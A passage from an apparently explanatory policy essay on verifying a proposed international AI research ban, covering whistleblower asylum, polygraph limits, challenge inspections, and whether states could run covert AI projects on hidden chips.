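Under the draft agreement, members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and arrange a safe route out. Precedents include a 1949 American law that allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year, plus their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

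A government could try to stop researchers from reporting violations by watching their families or taking away their passports. Scher and colleagues point out that their draft agreement makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself, which other members could punish with sanctions. The threat of sanctions may do little to restrain a government that is already hiding a much more serious breach. The other members would also have to find out that a researcher was in prison, and why.

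*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's rewards for whistleblowers and extending asylum to their families. Someone living under a hostile government can't safely spend a large foreign payment, so a reward would be worth much more to an informant who could also leave.

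Scher and colleagues recognise that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Some people may also invent allegations to get money or asylum. An Iraqi code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States cited his account in its case for war in 2003, and in 2011 he admitted that he had invented it. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that inspectors could confirm independently, but a false report could still start an international crisis before inspectors had checked it.

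Leaders could also make reporting easier for loyal officials. Scher proposes that they publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who had approved a secret project could make such a declaration insincerely, but it would still give subordinates official grounds to object.

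### Lie detection

Reliable lie detection would make interviews much more useful. Scher proposes funding research into it and testing both AI researchers and officials who would probably know about a secret project. A state could train its officials to beat the test or let investigators interview only people who knew nothing. Scher accepts that the technology is unproven, but argues that investigators could use even a weak signal to decide where to look next.

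Polygraphs, which record signs such as heart rate and sweating during questioning, are already widely used, with more than 2.5 million screenings a year according to MIT Technology Review, although many studies have cast doubt on the validity of polygraphs. In 2002 an independent panel concluded that they were too flawed for general security screening and could let skilled spies through, according to the Reuters report *Spies Get Past Polygraphs, Panel Says* (2002).

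The US National Research Council's panel illustrated the problem with an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The panel expected real screening to be less accurate.

In the first version of the example, failing the test raises the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. This helps somewhat in deciding whom to interview again, which supports Scher's reply. But a failed test is far too weak as evidence to justify accusing a foreign government of breaking a treaty.

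Human judgment is not a proven substitute. Researchers once tested 15,000 people and picked out 50 who seemed exceptionally good at spotting lies. A psychologist told The Intercept (2020) that their results were due to chance, since a few of 15,000 coins flipped ten times each will come up heads every time. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported in 2008 that technology was far from being able to detect malicious intent from people's bodies or behaviour. According to Aftergood (2021), it added that cultural differences made the task harder. Inspectors from a rival country would face the same difficulty.

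Researchers disagree about whether better lie detectors would be desirable. *Plan A*, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, lists faster development of lie detectors among its suggestions for further work. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. For example, a government running a secret project could test its staff every month and remove anyone who was thinking of reporting it.

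### From a report to an inspection

An insider's report still has to lead to proof. The draft agreement allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host country would have 24 hours to let them in. During that time, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Even the easiest case in Parshall's calculations required 77 random inspections a year, so inspectors would need good information about where to go.

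The agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

As their main safeguard, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence agencies. A veto would also look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries could presume that a government refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, no member may refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher points out that no country has ever requested one.

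### Whether cheating would make an agreement worthless

A common objection to an AI treaty is that a country such as China would sign it and start a secret project. In a reply, MIRI argues that governments could find most of the world's chips and nearly all new ones. The reply's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. That number should fall as chips wear out.

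The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes a similar view of hidden chips but recommends a different agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and keep developing AI under supervision, but delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.25% of the scenario's world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029.

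Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, says the forecasters expect governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a country training AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The idea is that a covert project would have too little computing power to catch up with the supervised ones.

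This argument depends on the supervised projects continuing to advance. Under MIRI's proposed halt, a covert project would be the only one moving forward, so its share of the world's chips would matter less than how many it had. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

By that measure, even the low end of MIRI's guess is a serious violation. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same rate, 10,000 would take 28 hours and 500,000 about half an hour. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, so a run that passes it need not produce anything close to superintelligence. But a covert project of the size MIRI considers likely could repeat the violation hundreds of times a year.

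Research is even harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. In its reply to the cheating objection, MIRI says about two-thirds needed fewer than 16, so the draft's limits on chips would prevent only about a third of such work. This admission is more credible because MIRI's researchers have an interest in showing that a halt is enforceable.

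However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need many more chips to find out which are useful. MIRI suggests that inspectors check the code of every monitored run above 10²² FLOP for unapproved methods. A secret project would then have to use its own hidden chips for large experiments. This would slow a project with 1,000 chips much more than one with 500,000.

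The shortage of experts could also expose a covert project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. MIRI guesses that if the best 500 stopped work, algorithms would improve at a third of the current speed. Foreign intelligence agencies could keep track of 500 people and investigate if 50 of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

Scher also expects a ban to reduce research on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It fits private researchers better than government ones, because a scientist in a secret state project would have the government's protection and might see the work as a patriotic duty.

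Automating AI research weakens the argument about experts. MIRI's author assumed that people still did most of this research and warned that checking compliance with a ban would be harder once AI systems could do it. Leading developers have since given AI much of this work. Scher writes that once AI can do the research, a violator needs only computing power, and he considers unknown data centres the most difficult challenge. A project that used AI for its research would still need people to build and maintain the data centre, but they might not know what it was for.

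MIRI's author also relies on the threat of punishment to deter violations. He expects that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that refused adequate inspections. That might deter a small country. But carrying out the threat against a nuclear power could start a war, so leaders would want very strong evidence first, and a covert project would try to leave them with only suspicions.

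An agreement could greatly slow a cheating country even without detecting it. If a country that could have used 50 million chips had to hide its work on 500,000, it would have a hundredth of the computing power. The strongest objection is that countries that complied would slow down too, and might learn too late that a rival had not. Plan A reduces this risk by letting supervised projects stay ahead, but this means accepting the dangers of developing more capable AI.

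Any advantage from controlling chips also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. In six years it would need about 14, which is fewer than the draft would require anyone to declare. A successful ban on research would slow this trend, but secret research could continue it.

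Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements between countries that do not trust each other become impossible once a few scattered computers can train a dangerous model. Such agreements can also collapse for political reasons. START I and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, less than three years after concluding it.
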